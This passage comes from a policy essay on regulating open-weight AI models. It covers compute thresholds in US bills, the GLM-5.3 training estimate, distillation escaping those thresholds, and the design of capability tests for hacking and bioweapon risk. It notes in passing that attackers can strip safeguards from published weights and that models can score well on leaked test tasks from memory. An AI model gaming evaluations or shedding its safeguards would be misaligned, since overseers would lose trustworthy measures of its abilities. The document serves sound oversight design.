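None of these replies removes the leak. Only a rule that China also enforced could do that, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too. This seems right, since a pandemic that started with an open-weight model would spread across borders. Cooperation on hacking is less promising, because each government has spies who break into the other's computers, and each may hope that a strong model will hurt its rival more.

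Some breaches of a testing agreement would also be unusually easy to detect. If China allowed a company to publish a model that could help someone make a weapon, American laboratories could download it and find out within days. By then it would be too late to undo the breach, so each side would need to see the other's test results before publication. The voluntary steps by Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that at least some Chinese developers would accept a test, though both companies chose their own tests and went on to publish.

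### Why computing power is a poor trigger

Legislators often define dangerous models by the computing power used in training. This figure is easy to calculate, hard to dispute, and known to the developer before training ends. But it is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

Initial training takes roughly six operations for each token and each weight that the model uses on that token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion at a time. If its developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, the total would be

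$$6 \times (40 \times 10^9) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}.$$

If the assumed number of tokens is right, GLM-5.3's training compute is just over the EU's threshold but only about a ninth of the $10^{26}$ threshold in FRONTIER and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Reinforcement learning would have to use more than eight times as much computing power as the initial training for the model to reach $10^{26}$. GLM-5.3, which American officials considered the best open-weight model yet at hacking, would therefore probably have fallen below the threshold in both bills.

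Distillation makes this worse. Fine-tuning the same model on 270 billion tokens of another model's answers, the low estimate for the text described in the June letter about Alibaba, adds about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 0.6%. The student may gain abilities that took its teacher far more computing power to acquire, but FRONTIER counts only the original training run and the changes the developer then makes. The total excludes the teacher's training because another company did it.

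FRONTIER would also let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare harmless models as computing gets cheaper. But as training methods improve, developers can train models with the same hacking skill using less computing power, and the regulator would need to lower the threshold to cover them. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it.

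### What a capability test would need

A rule based on what a model can do would avoid these problems, but only with a suitable test. For open weights, examiners should test the model an attacker could make from them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing the version the developer intends to publish would measure safeguards that an attacker could remove.

The examiners can't rely on the developer's account of what it trained the model to do. Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company intended. To decide which models to examine, a regulator could use a cheap programming test, since hacking skill tends to come with programming skill. Any model that did nearly as well as the best open-weight models would have to take the full test. This rule would cover a distilled model however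 little its training cost, but would exempt most university models.

The pass mark should correspond to an ability that matters outside the test, such as completing an attack on a defended network or helping beginners complete a harmless laboratory task that they fail without the model. Even then, a small test is unreliable for models near the pass mark. Suppose a law barred publication of any model that solved at least half of 41 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be barred by chance about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 60% would be allowed about as often. Using more tasks would reduce these errors, as would giving a second test to models that score close to the pass mark.

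If the tasks are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. But when they are classified, as under the June order, a developer that fails can't check whether the examiners made a mistake. An independent panel with access to the tasks could hear appeals without publishing them.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being adopted. That is a fair warning about any law that sets a particular benchmark or number of operations, but it applies less to a law that specifies the harm and lets examiners update the test tasks. Examiners would also have to retest old models as attackers' methods improved, although for weights already published, a bad result could only be used to warn defenders.
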